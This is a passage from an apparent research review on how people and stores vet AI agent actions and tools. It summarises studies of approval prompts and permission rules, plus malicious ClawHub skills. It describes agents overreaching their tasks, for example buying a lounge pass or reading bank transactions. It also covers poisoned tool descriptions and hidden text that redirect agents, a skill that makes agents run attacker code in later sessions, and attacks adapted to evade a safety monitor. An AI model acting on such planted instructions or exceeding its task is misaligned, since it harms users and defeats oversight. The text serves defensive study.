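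Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used requests like this one to compare four approval displays. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each display. After two practice requests, each participant judged six requests that respected the user's instructions and six that violated them, for 960 decisions in all. Some violations were visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. Others could be recognized only by knowing what the agent had done earlier.

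The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The next display added the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient. The log display also quoted the user's original instructions and listed everything the agent had done so far in chronological order. The consequence display contained the same facts as the log display, but put the user's restriction at the top and, just above the buttons, a sentence that combined the request with its history. In the invoice case, participants read in this sentence that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and they had to decide for themselves whether that broke the restriction.

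| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence display | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

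Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Participants with the log approved 27 fewer harmful requests than those with the conventional prompt, and those with the consequence display approved ten fewer still. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that rearranging the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the rearrangement may have had no effect on safety. It did save about five seconds per decision.

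Participants also answered questions about what each request would do. They got 57% right with the conventional prompt and 82% with the consequence display, so many of the unsafe approvals probably came from people who had misunderstood the request. This agrees with the public reports of damaged files, in which uninformative prompts were a recurring problem. Even with all the relevant facts on the screen, though, participants approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, including seven of the 40 whose violation was visible in the request itself.

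The experiment had only 20 people per display, so two or three careless participants could change a result noticeably. Its analysis was also not preregistered. Every consequence sentence was correct, which real software can't guarantee. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, the monitoring program that would supply these sentences raised an alert at 107 of 120 harmful steps and five of 120 harmless ones. Those rates are better than any group of participants achieved, though on different test cases. When the attacks were adapted to evade the program, its detection rate for violations that depend on earlier steps fell from 86% to 75%. If the program misses a danger, the summary the user reads will leave it out. Developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews added little of their own, so users may not look far beyond such a summary either.

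### Turning approvals into hit rates

With the conventional prompt, participants rejected 54 of 120 harmful requests (a hit rate of 45.0%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones (a false alarm rate of 8.3%). With the consequence display, they rejected 91 harmful requests (75.8%) and 17 harmless ones (14.2%).

Since both rates rose, people may simply have become more willing to refuse. The formula for *d′*, which measures how well somebody tells two kinds of item apart, can check this:

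conventional prompt: *d′* = *z*(45.0%) − *z*(8.3%) = −0.13 + 1.38 ≈ 1.3

consequence display: *d′* = *z*(75.8%) − *z*(14.2%) = 0.70 + 1.07 ≈ 1.8

So people became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They also became more willing to refuse, as their reluctance to object (*c*) fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. If *d′* had stayed at 1.3 while the false alarm rate rose to 14.2%, the hit rate would have been about 57%. Greater willingness to refuse therefore accounts for roughly 12 points of the 31-point rise in the hit rate, and better discrimination for the other 19. These figures are approximate because they pool the answers of 20 people per display.

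Better evidence improved people's judgement here, whereas rarity in the picture searches mainly changed people's threshold. Telling people to be more careful cannot be relied on to improve judgement.

The next calculation asks what these rates would mean if harmful requests were rare. Take 10,000 requests with a base rate of 1%, so that 100 are harmful and 9,900 harmless:

| | Conventional prompt | Consequence display |
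|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 45 | 76 |
| Harmful requests approved | 55 | 24 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 825 | about 1,400 |
| Share of rejections that are of harmful requests | 5.2% | 5.1% |

With either display, only about one in 20 rejected requests would be harmful. The share is the same because, at a given base rate, it depends on the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, and that ratio is about 5.4 for both displays. The consequence display still more than halves the number of harmful requests that get through, but it adds nearly 600 mistaken refusals and doubles the reading time. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistaken refusal does. A user who wrongly refuses to let an agent send a file loses a minute, which is minor compared with leaking a customer list.

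People who are wrong 19 times out of 20 when they object will probably start to object less. The table assumes they don't, because it applies rates measured when half of the requests were harmful to a setting where only 1% are. When Fleck and Mitroff reduced the share of pictures with a target from half to 2%, their participants' reluctance to report a target rose by about 0.8 standard deviations. The same shift here would lower the hit rate from 76% to 46% with the consequence display and from 45% to 18% with the conventional prompt. False alarms would fall to about 3% and 1.5%, and between 11% and 13% of rejections would be justified. The size of the shift comes from a study of people looking for hammers among toys, and nobody has measured it for approval prompts. But the calculation shows how an experiment with many attacks can make a display look more protective than it would be in daily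 use.

### Why standing rules let more through

Software makers have tried to reduce the number of prompts by letting a language model decide which actions need a person's approval, or by letting users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both methods with prompts for every action. The 113 participants lived in the United States and had no professional background in software.

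Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 proposed actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. Yan calls these overreach. No attacker was involved, and every prompt described the action in plain language.

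The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) and 94.1% of the necessary ones. They blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions (hits) and 6% of the necessary ones (false alarms), which gives a *d′* of about 1.8, as high as with the consequence display. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but these requests were easier to judge than the invoice file because a person only had to remember the task and notice that a lounge pass wasn't part of it.

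Yan counted an action as overreach if it fell outside the assigned task, whether or not it would do harm, so not all the approvals were mistakes. Someone may be glad that the agent phoned the airport to confirm the flight, or decide that $12 travel insurance is a good idea. The phone call was allowed by 30 of the 34 people, and without it the share of overreaching actions approved falls to 32%.

The 35 people in the rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. More overreach got through in this group than in either of the others.

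| Arrangement | People | Overreaching actions that led to a prompt | Approved at the prompt | Carried out in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 238 of 238 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model chooses when to prompt | 44 | 308 of 308 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 199 of 245 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

Most of the overreaching actions that went through did so because users approved them at a prompt, not because a rule allowed them. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through, so rules that applied without a prompt usually stopped the agent. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 actions back to users, who approved 133 of them (67%). If they had approved only 40.3%, like the people who saw every prompt, about 39% of all overreach would have gone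 through and the rules would have done no harm.

The higher approval rate among people with rules is harder to explain. Those most inclined to refuse may have chosen "never", which would leave more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that a rule decided, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, which is still well above 40%. Perhaps people relaxed after setting rules because they believed they had already made the important decisions. Yan's experiment can't test that idea, but participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that allowed the most actions.

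Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision. Before the simulated day began, participants had answered questions about what an assistant should do in similar situations. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" about an action that later led to a prompt, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Firm rules can also block necessary actions. Someone who forbids all spending loses the ride to the airport, for example, and the "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in total. No necessary action in the simulation involved private information, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, though they couldn't have known in advance that a ban would block nothing they needed.

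Recruitment for this comparison was flawed because Yan added people to the rules group at the end, without random assignment, to bring it closer in size to the others. However, the original random sample gave a similar result, though it had only 16 people in the rules group. Those 16 blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people with a prompt for every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The difference between the rules group and the group with a model was less certain, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

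People may be more willing to commit to narrower rules. For *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues gave 16 people ordinary permission prompts and prompts from a system called ConLeash, which offered limited standing permissions, such as searching only within a certain folder. Participants chose a limited "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited version in 13.3% of their decisions with the ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash. In a questionnaire beforehand, only three of the 16 had said that they read permission prompts carefully. The results cover people's choices and preferences, so they don't show that anyone refused more harmful requests. Yan's participants had to write broad rules for actions they hadn't seen yet, while ConLeash's users could set a narrow rule while looking at a real request. That could explain why the first group avoided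 firm rules and the second accepted them, although the two studies also differ in their participants and tasks.

### Failing to notice a compromised agent

People may also have to judge an agent's work when nothing has warned them to be suspicious. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete everyday and professional tasks with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, replying to emails or comparing travel options. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

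Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. Something seemed wrong to 8.6% of those who saw a single disclaimer at the start, 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% of those whose work was interrupted by an alert when the agent produced suspicious output. The average across the three groups was 14.1%. The 8.6% figure applies only to the disclaimer group, though reports of it can be read as covering all 303 participants.

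The same paper also gives a much lower figure of 2.7%. The 8.6% figure counts everyone who answered "yes" or "unsure", whatever problem they had in mind, while the 2.7% counts only those who also described the attack correctly. The lower figure probably understates how well people were protected, because someone with a vague suspicion might stop and check, which could be enough to prevent harm. But 8.6% may overstate it. Every task contained an attack, so we don't know how many people would have answered "unsure" about an honest agent's work.

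In one task, the agent compared the fares of two ride services, and the poisoned description of one service's tool contained an instruction to add ten dollars to the competitor's price. Participants saw the agent's comparison but not the description. With the disclaimer, 7.9% noticed a problem, and with the interrupting alert, 15% did. In another task, hidden text made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. This time, 6.3% noticed a problem with the disclaimer and 40% with the alert. Participants could see the odd spelling on the page but would have had to look up the competitor's fare elsewhere. An interruption helps more when the person can check the suspicion quickly, though each of these percentages is based on few people.

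Li and colleagues also describe an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with advanced technical or coding expertise noticed attacks less often than other participants. In the disclaimer group, 6.8% of the experts perceived a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others, or about five of 69 people against 11 of 114. Chance could easily produce a gap this small, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The gaps in the other two groups are also small and in the same direction. These results suggest that expertise offers little protection, but they don't establish that it makes people more vulnerable. Similarly, years of programming experience made no significant difference to whether reviewers found the flaws in Java code.

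Participants who were confident of spotting an AI system's mistakes noticed about as many attacks as those who weren't. Only 24% of the disclaimer group noticed the disclaimer. Some people who missed an attack took the warnings as a sign of quality, and one said an alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

Most participants missed the attacks on any reading of the paper, but the exact percentages deserve some caution because parts of the paper are inconsistent. The experiment is described as having three groups of about 100 people, but the results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The paper also reports that 85 participants, or 28%, perceived an attack, which conflicts with the lower figures. Both could be right if 85 people noticed something in at least one of their three tasks and the lower figures refer to single tasks, but Li and colleagues describe the lower figures as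 shares of participants.

### Judging a tool before it does anything

None of these participants had to vet a tool's manifest, which is a different job from approving an action. Someone approving an action knows what they asked for and can check whether the action serves that purpose, which Yan's participants did in about eight seconds per prompt. Someone vetting a manifest has no particular task to compare it with, so they have to imagine how the description might influence a model across all the tasks users could give it, including tasks that involve other tools. The consequence display's main advantages are also missing at that stage, because the user hasn't set a restriction yet and the agent has no history of actions.

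Vetting a manifest is easier in some ways than approving actions, because it happens once per version instead of many times a day, the reader can take ten minutes over it, and a colleague can give a second opinion. So the hit rates of 45% to 76% for actions can't serve as estimates for manifests, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low.

The closest evidence on the permissions a tool requests comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which personal data it could share with particular tools, such as a travel-booking service. In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers had added data that the tool didn't need. Every question carried a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

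The result depended on whether people realised that the data was unnecessary. When they thought the tool needed it, they shared it 78.2% of the time and refused about 22% of the time. When they recognised that the tool did not need it, they refused nearly three times as often (62.5%), but still shared the data in more than a third of cases. The hit rate for all unnecessary requests must therefore lie between 22% and 62.5%, depending on how often people recognise that a request is unnecessary.

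People also seemed to judge data by how private it sounded. They withheld a child's name in 65% of cases and passport details in 54%, although the task often requires these. They shared the name of an online workspace in 89% of cases when the tool didn't need it. People might therefore overlook a malicious tool's request for data that doesn't sound private, but resist giving a legitimate tool a passport number it needs.

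The requests and the data were imaginary, and the researchers decided what each tool needed. Wu and colleagues also asked about privacy concerns first, because earlier research had found that such questions make people more cautious. These questions and the repeated warnings probably made participants more careful than a user who just wants to book a flight.

There is little direct evidence on how people judge tool descriptions. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), 20 raters found blatant instructions suspicious but did not distinguish the best-disguised descriptions from benign ones.

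### How the code review predictions fared

Code review research suggested that people would notice familiar, conspicuous attacks and miss most others. The raters' responses to tool descriptions fit that pattern, as did the performance of people working with a compromised agent. But people who had to press "allow" or "deny" did better than the most pessimistic version of the prediction, stopping 45% of harmful requests with a conventional prompt and 60% of overreaching actions with a plain one. The prompt itself may have made them think about security, but the attacks differed too much between the studies to be sure.

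The experiments support the prediction that reviewers need better evidence, not just more caution. Participants made better judgements when they saw an action's exact inputs and history, and those who understood what a tool needed refused more of its unnecessary requests. The gap between what people say and what they do also reappeared, as participants approved actions they had said an assistant should never take. Their confidence was a poor predictor of their ability to notice an attack.

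Attacks spread across several steps or tools should be harder to catch, and Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this. With the log, participants approved 29 of 80 requests whose harm depended on earlier steps (36%) and 10 of 40 whose harm was visible in the request (25%). With the consequence display, they approved 22 of 80 (27.5%) and 7 of 40 (17.5%). However, violations that depended on a chain of several steps were not the hardest to catch, as participants approved 7 of 30 with each display (23%). These subgroups are too small to settle the question.

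Workflow length had no visible effect in the same experiment. Participants with the log approved 20 of 60 harmful requests in the longest workflows (12 steps) and 19 of 60 in shorter ones. The prediction that people pay less attention to long material failed this test, though a 12-step log is short compared with the manifests of a server with 17 tools.

Contrary to a second prediction, users did not judge prompts better when software approved the clearly safe requests for them. In Yan's experiment, the model approved eight necessary actions by itself and asked the user about the other three and all seven overreaching ones. This raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%. Yet people approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than those who saw every prompt. The prediction may still hold for long working days, since 18 prompts took people less than two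 and a half minutes on average and gave them little chance to tire. People may also have trusted the model's screening and assumed that whatever reached them was acceptable.

Several other predictions remain untested. The most promising was that asking approvers a specific question about security would help, since an instruction about security helped code reviewers. None of these experiments included such a question. The closest thing was the one-time disclaimer, which most people didn't notice.

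No experiment gave people a wrong or empty scanner report, so it is unknown whether they would still read the manifest if they got one. The experiments also didn't vary the publisher's reputation, or change a tool after approval to see whether anyone noticed.

The largest gaps in these experiments are that they don't show how people respond when attacks are rare or when they have to approve many requests. Harmful requests made up half of those in one experiment and 39% in another, and every task with a compromised agent contained an attack. The longest series had 18 prompts, and Claude Code users may see that many in an hour. By Anthropic's count, those users accepted 93% of prompts. A better test would give people several hundred manifests over a few weeks, with only a handful poisoned, and compare the share of poisoned manifests they catch at the beginning and the end.

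## How well app and voice-assistant stores have reviewed third-party software

App stores have employed people to judge strangers' software since at least 2008, when Apple's App Store opened. Their reviewers work from a stated purpose, a list of the data or permissions the software requests, and a short trial. The reviewer of an agent tool has much the same material. The closest match is the review of apps for voice assistants, because a voice app runs on its developer's own server, as many MCP servers do. The store's reviewers can talk to it but can't read its code. (Amazon calls its voice apps "skills", but they are unrelated to the packages of instructions that agents use.)

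### Rule-breaking voice apps submitted as a test

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested store review by submitting voice apps that were each meant to break one of 55 rules on content or privacy. Over 15 months from April 2019, they sent 234 apps to Amazon's Alexa store and 381 to Google Assistant's. Most of the apps were simple, and those that told stories asked for personal information in their first sentence, so that a reviewer could easily catch them.

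Amazon eventually certified all 234 apps, some after repeated attempts, and Google certified 148 (39%) of the apps it received. On first submission, Amazon certified 193 and rejected 41 (17.5%). That rejection rate may overstate how well its review worked, because nine of the rejections were for interface faults.

The researchers then altered the 41 rejected apps so that the forbidden content appeared only after several sessions, for example after the fifth. Amazon certified 38 of them on the second attempt and the other three later. Most may not have needed the disguise. If every review had the same 82% chance of approving a rule-breaking app, about 34 of the 41 would have passed a second review unchanged. Some apps did pass uncorrected on resubmission. One that contained hate speech was rejected twice, for slightly different reasons, and then certified with the same content. A store that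 catches only a small share of rule-breaking apps offers very little protection if attackers can keep resubmitting them.

Google's results varied greatly with the type of violation:

| Violation | Certified by Amazon | Certified by Google |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable content in a children's app | 5 of 5 | 0 of 24 |
| Collecting health information | 4 of 4 | 0 of 12 |
| Misusing a trademark | 5 of 5 | 2 of 10 |
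| Collecting children's personal information | 7 of 7 | 5 of 25 |
| False or misleading medical claims | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |

A reviewer can recognise a request for health information from the question alone, but needs some medical knowledge to recognise a false claim about a treatment. Similarly, code reviewers could identify weak password protection only if they knew that MD5 was weak. The numbers in each row are small, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large to be due to sampling chance.

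Google's overall figure is harder to interpret. The researchers tested Google on some rules that their own list of 55 marks as Amazon's alone. For example, Google certified all five apps that recommended other developers' voice apps, but it may have had no rule against this. That would make Google's review look worse than it was. A safety measure made it look better than it was. Before the most harmful content, the apps announced that they contained "policy-violating content for testing", and Google rejected some of them because they appeared to be unfinished tests. Amazon certified apps with the same announcement, including some that had it in their written descriptions.

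The announcement was one of several steps to limit harm. Once a store had certified an app, the researchers removed the forbidden content and left only a harmless version available for a few days. They deleted any personal data and found from usage records that a few people had enabled the apps but nobody had been affected. Their university's ethics board had approved the study and waived the requirement for the reviewers' consent, since a warning could have changed the results. Wu and Lu gave the same reason for not warning the Linux maintainers.

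Amazon told the researchers that it had added more certification checks, and Google promised to keep improving its process. The rates therefore describe the stores in 2019 and 2020, not now.

### What the voice-app reviewers seemed to check

Neither company disclosed how much of its review was manual. Cheng and colleagues inferred from the inconsistent decisions that the review relied heavily on manual testing. They found that testers normally tried fewer than three spoken responses, so some misses happened because the tester never reached the forbidden response, not because of inattention.

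In other cases the tester did reach it. One children's app asked for the user's full name, although its developer had supplied no privacy policy and had declared that the app collected no personal information. The researchers' database contained full names that a human or automated tester at Amazon had entered during the review, but Amazon still certified the app.

Amazon's review seems to have relied heavily on what developers declared about their own apps. Amazon asked developers to complete a form about privacy and compliance, rejected apps whose developers admitted a violation on it, and usually certified those whose developers denied one. Relying on an agent tool's annotations carries the same risk, because a reviewer who checks a manifest mainly against its author's other statements will catch honest developers more often than dishonest ones.

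Amazon also missed signs that could be seen only by comparing submissions. The researchers submitted 20 apps from one account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved all of them that day. Many of their apps shared a template and even internal variable names. A person who reviews one app at a time can't be expected to notice such repetition, but software can find it easily.

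### Approved apps that changed later

Both stores let developers change the program on their servers without another review, so reviewers cannot catch changes made after certification. Cheng and colleagues submitted a children's app that asked only for a first name. After Amazon certified it, they changed the question to ask for a full name and collected one from a test user.

The app that Amazon reviewed did, however, contain a suspicious field. It accepted surnames, cities and street names as well as first names, far more than the app needed at the time. The researchers had declared this field because Alexa passed a user's words to the developer only if they matched a type of answer that the developer had declared in advance. Amazon didn't object to it. On Google's platform the researchers didn't need such a field, because a standard catch-all type accepted anything the user said. Google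 later removed that type from its developer tools.

This suggests that reviewers could check tool manifests for free-text inputs, which can carry almost anything. Narrower inputs limit what a server can collect if its program later turns malicious. A reviewer could ask for the removal of the Receipt Finder's optional free-text `note` field without knowing whether the author has bad intentions.

A larger study by Lentzsch and colleagues covered 90,194 Alexa voice apps available in seven countries. According to The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021), the study found that developers could publish under any name, including a false one, and could change an app's code after approval to trick users into revealing sensitive information. Amazon would have needed to verify developers' identities and keep checking apps after certifying them, since reading submissions more carefully would have solved neither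 problem.

### How much time reviewers have

Apple publishes enough data for a rough estimate of the time its reviewers spend on each submission. It reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Every new app and every update goes through both an automated check and a human review. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), which EU law requires, lists 596 people working on content moderation in the middle of that year. If each of them worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing but review submissions, the average would be:

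596 people × 1,800 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 9,100,620 submissions ≈ 7 minutes

That is about 68 submissions per person per working day. The average review time could be shorter, because some of these staff handle advertisements or users' ratings. It could also be longer, because Apple's count covers staff who moderate material already in the store, and Apple may have other people who review only new submissions. A year later the headcount was 687 across four teams that included app review, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (2026). With that many people and the 2025 volume, the average would be about eight minutes per submission.

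The average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. Many submissions are updates, and some of these may need only a glance, which would leave more time for new apps. Apple uses AI to flag suspicious changes and similarities between apps so that reviewers can concentrate on them. But seven minutes would be a short time to install an unfamiliar app, try its main functions and compare them with its description.

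The same calculation isn't possible for Google Play because Google does not give the total number of submissions. It blocked more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps from publication in 2025. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 1,110 people who worked on Google Play content in English in the first half of that year. This count includes engineers and managers, as well as reviewers who also work on other Google services.

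### Why a count of rejections is not a hit rate

Apple's 23% is its rejection rate for all submissions, not for harmful ones. About 1.35 million of the rejected submissions broke performance rules, which cover problems like unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions. Only about 151,000 broke safety rules, although others broke privacy rules, which Apple counts separately. Developers can also submit an app several times, so one app may account for several rejections.

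Apple doesn't know how many malicious apps its reviewers missed, so even a precise count of the ones they rejected would not give a hit rate. The software projects with public review records also don't know how much their reviewers missed. Cheng and colleagues could calculate a hit rate because they had made every rule-breaking app themselves.

Yearly changes in the number of blocked apps are just as ambiguous. Google Play blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023 and 2.36 million in 2024, according to the technology news site heise online, but only 1.75 million in 2025. Google attributes the fall to measures, such as verifying developers, that discourage attackers from trying. That is plausible, but the number would also fall if reviewers missed more apps that should have been blocked.

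In 2024 Apple rejected more than 43,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features and removed more than 17,000 apps for "bait-and-switch" changes after approval (Apple, *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions*, 2025). A year later the rejections had fallen to about 22,000 and the removals had risen to nearly 59,000 (Apple, *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions*, 2026). The removed apps had passed review by a person. Attackers may have learned to wait until after review to add the harmful part. Apple may also have become better at finding apps that changed, or worse at finding features hidden in the original submission.

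Appeals provide some evidence about false alarms, but not a false alarm rate. In the first half of 2025, Google upheld 17,513 Google Play decisions that people in the EU had challenged and reversed 7,179, or 29% of the total. Apple restored 423 apps in 2025 after 26,305 appeals against removal, or 1.6%. These percentages depend on who appeals and what new information they provide. An honest developer may fix the problem and resubmit, while a fraudulent one may appeal because appealing is free.

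The companies could plant bad submissions to measure how often their reviewers catch them, much as airports test screeners with threat images. Apple does not publish error rates even for its automated tools. According to PPC Land, Apple argues that those rates don't matter because people make the final decisions. The experiment with GPT-4's code reviews suggests otherwise, since developers focused mostly on the lines the software had commented on. If Apple's reviewers also concentrate on what the software flags, they will often miss the problems it misses.

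### How agent tool directories divide the work

Stores review software by checking the publisher's identity, running automated checks on the product, and having a person read or test it. Agent tool directories rely mostly on the first two.

OpenAI and the official MCP registry have stronger identity checks than the Alexa store had. Cheng and colleagues found that Amazon did not verify the contact details developers gave when they registered.

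Automated checks, such as Anthropic's scans of submitted servers, are also common. Before ClawHub lists a skill, three scanners examine it and a language model uses their results to reach a verdict (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). OpenAI periodically compares manifests to detect changes made after approval, and Apple uses tools to do the same for apps.

The directories differ most from Apple in their use of human review. Apple has a person review every submission. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to that for every tool, and ClawHub uses a language model to reach its verdict before listing a tool. The user who installs a tool may therefore be the first person to review it.

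Users may overestimate how well stores review apps. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 203 owners of voice assistants, and 71% of the Alexa users and 90% of the Google users said they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than 90% of each group thought that harmful apps should be rejected before publication. If people expect the same of an agent tool directory, they may read a tool's description less carefully because they assume that somebody checked the tool before listing it.

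### What imperfect review can still achieve

Store review can reduce harm even if reviewers miss many attacks, because it makes attacks harder to carry out. If reviewers rejected half of all malicious tools and the store banned the publisher after each rejection, an attacker would need an average of two verified identities to get one tool through. If the attacker could resubmit without penalty, the same reviewers would only delay the attack briefly. Google made large-scale abuse somewhat harder by limiting each developer to 12 voice apps unless they requested more, while Amazon set no limit.

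Apple closed about 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, nearly all for fraud, and refused more than 138,000 applications to become a developer. It also says that investigating one fraudulent app often leads to others by the same developer. A store that reviews publishers as well as products can reject a tool because its publisher has been caught before, even if a reviewer sees nothing wrong with the tool's description.

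Some evidence suggests that attackers avoid reviewed stores. Google's security software for Android identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. But Google gives no comparable number for malicious apps that users had installed from Google Play, so we can't tell from this how much safer its store is.

A store can also remove a harmful item after someone reports it. Google promptly removed a children's voice app after Cheng and colleagues reported that it asked for users' names. But removal often comes late. PPC Land, citing Apple's EU filing, reports that apps the company removed in the first half of 2026 had been downloaded about 260 million times. Not all of them were dangerous, since most of the apps Apple removed in the EU a year earlier were just outdated. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that many rule-breaking browser extensions also stayed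 available after they were discovered, and that these extensions resembled ones the store had already vetted.

Removing a listing may achieve less for agent tools than for voice apps. Amazon relays what an Alexa user says to the voice app's server, so it can cut off an app that proves harmful. The official MCP registry only lists where clients can find a server, and a client that has already connected can keep using the server after the listing is removed. To protect existing users, the client would have to check regularly for withdrawn tools and disconnect them.

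## What agent tool registries contain and what scanners catch

Open registries of agent tools use software for much of the checking that Apple pays people to do. Much of the research on these registries has examined ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw, so the evidence is mostly about skills. It may not apply to MCP servers, because a scanner can read every file in a skill but often can't read the code of a server that runs on its publisher's machine.

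### A catalogue with few visible readers

ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June, 91 days later. In June, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. People can read a skill without starring it or commenting, so this doesn't prove that nobody looked. But users will usually find no feedback from others on a skill.

The most downloaded 10% of skills accounted for 46.93% of all downloads, while half of the skills had 515 downloads or fewer. A team that limited its review to that 10% would still have about 6,500 skills to read.

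An automated search found signs of at least one privileged ability, such as running commands or using the network, in 85.06% of the skills it could read. Most skills need such abilities to be useful. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 6,309 listings from ClawHub and another registry, SkillsMP. About 70% had some consequential capability, but only 5.4% were judged malicious or suspicious. A user who refused every skill that could run commands would refuse half of them.

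The permissions that skill authors declare are little help. An author can list the tools a skill uses, but in at least one major agent, listing a tool only removes its approval prompts and doesn't block unlisted tools. Of the 6,061 listings whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 declared any permissions, and 59% of those understated what the skill's files could do.

### The fake prerequisite

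Attackers reached ClawHub within weeks of its launch. The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, which it called the ClawHavoc campaign. It later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew, according to Koc and colleagues. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that another company, Antiy, counted 1,184 malicious uploads.

Most of these skills tried to trick users into installing malware by presenting it as a prerequisite. One was disguised as a Google Workspace helper and listed a program called `openclaw-agent` under "Prerequisites". The instructions typically linked Windows users to a password-protected archive and Mac users to a web page with a command to paste into the Terminal. The command was encoded, so users couldn't see that it downloaded malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency keys. Keeping the command on a separate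 page also let the attacker change the malware without editing the published skill.

Guo and colleagues recovered 703 malicious ClawHub skills, including many that the registry had already deleted. A fake prerequisite appeared in 86.3% of them. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703, so hundreds of malicious skills can come from very few attackers. Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from the same collection and were left with only 193 skills (*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 2026).

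Someone who has heard of the trick can spot it quickly, much as programmers recognised SQL injection, but others may see only an installation step, which many legitimate skills also have. A dozen of the 703 skills were less conventional and were designed to take control of the agent itself. One, called project-init, changed the agent's settings so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

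ClawHub responded by adding screening by VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus products, and by its own ClawScan. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, then examined the registry between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could still download. OpenClaw deleted all five after the team reported them.

Two of the five posed as assistants for TradingView, a website for traders, and reused the fake prerequisite almost unchanged. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third, omnicogg, had a malicious command at the start of its README file, followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files, and ClawHub's audit page showed a pass for omnicogg. A person who opened the file would have seen the command first. The security company JFrog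 had publicly identified this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

The other two skills worked without conventional malware. One gave financial advice but told the agent to always use the publisher's referral links, which it fetched afresh each time. The other had users' agents pool cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. Someone reading the first skill could have found the instruction about links, but would still have had to decide whether it was fraud or aggressive marketing.

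Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five it found don't give a miss rate. *MalSkills* (2026) also reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks, including ClawHub.

### Why published rates differ so much

Estimates of how many skills are malicious range from about one in 600 to nearly half. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) gives the lowest estimate. It selected 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380, ran them in an isolated environment and confirmed that 157 behaved maliciously.

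| Source | What the figure counts | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Flagged by a scanner and confirmed by people | 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub's automated verdict of "malicious" | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues | "Malicious" or "suspicious" verdict from a language model | 5.4% |
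| Koi's audit, early 2026 | Malicious skills during the ClawHavoc campaign | 11.9% |
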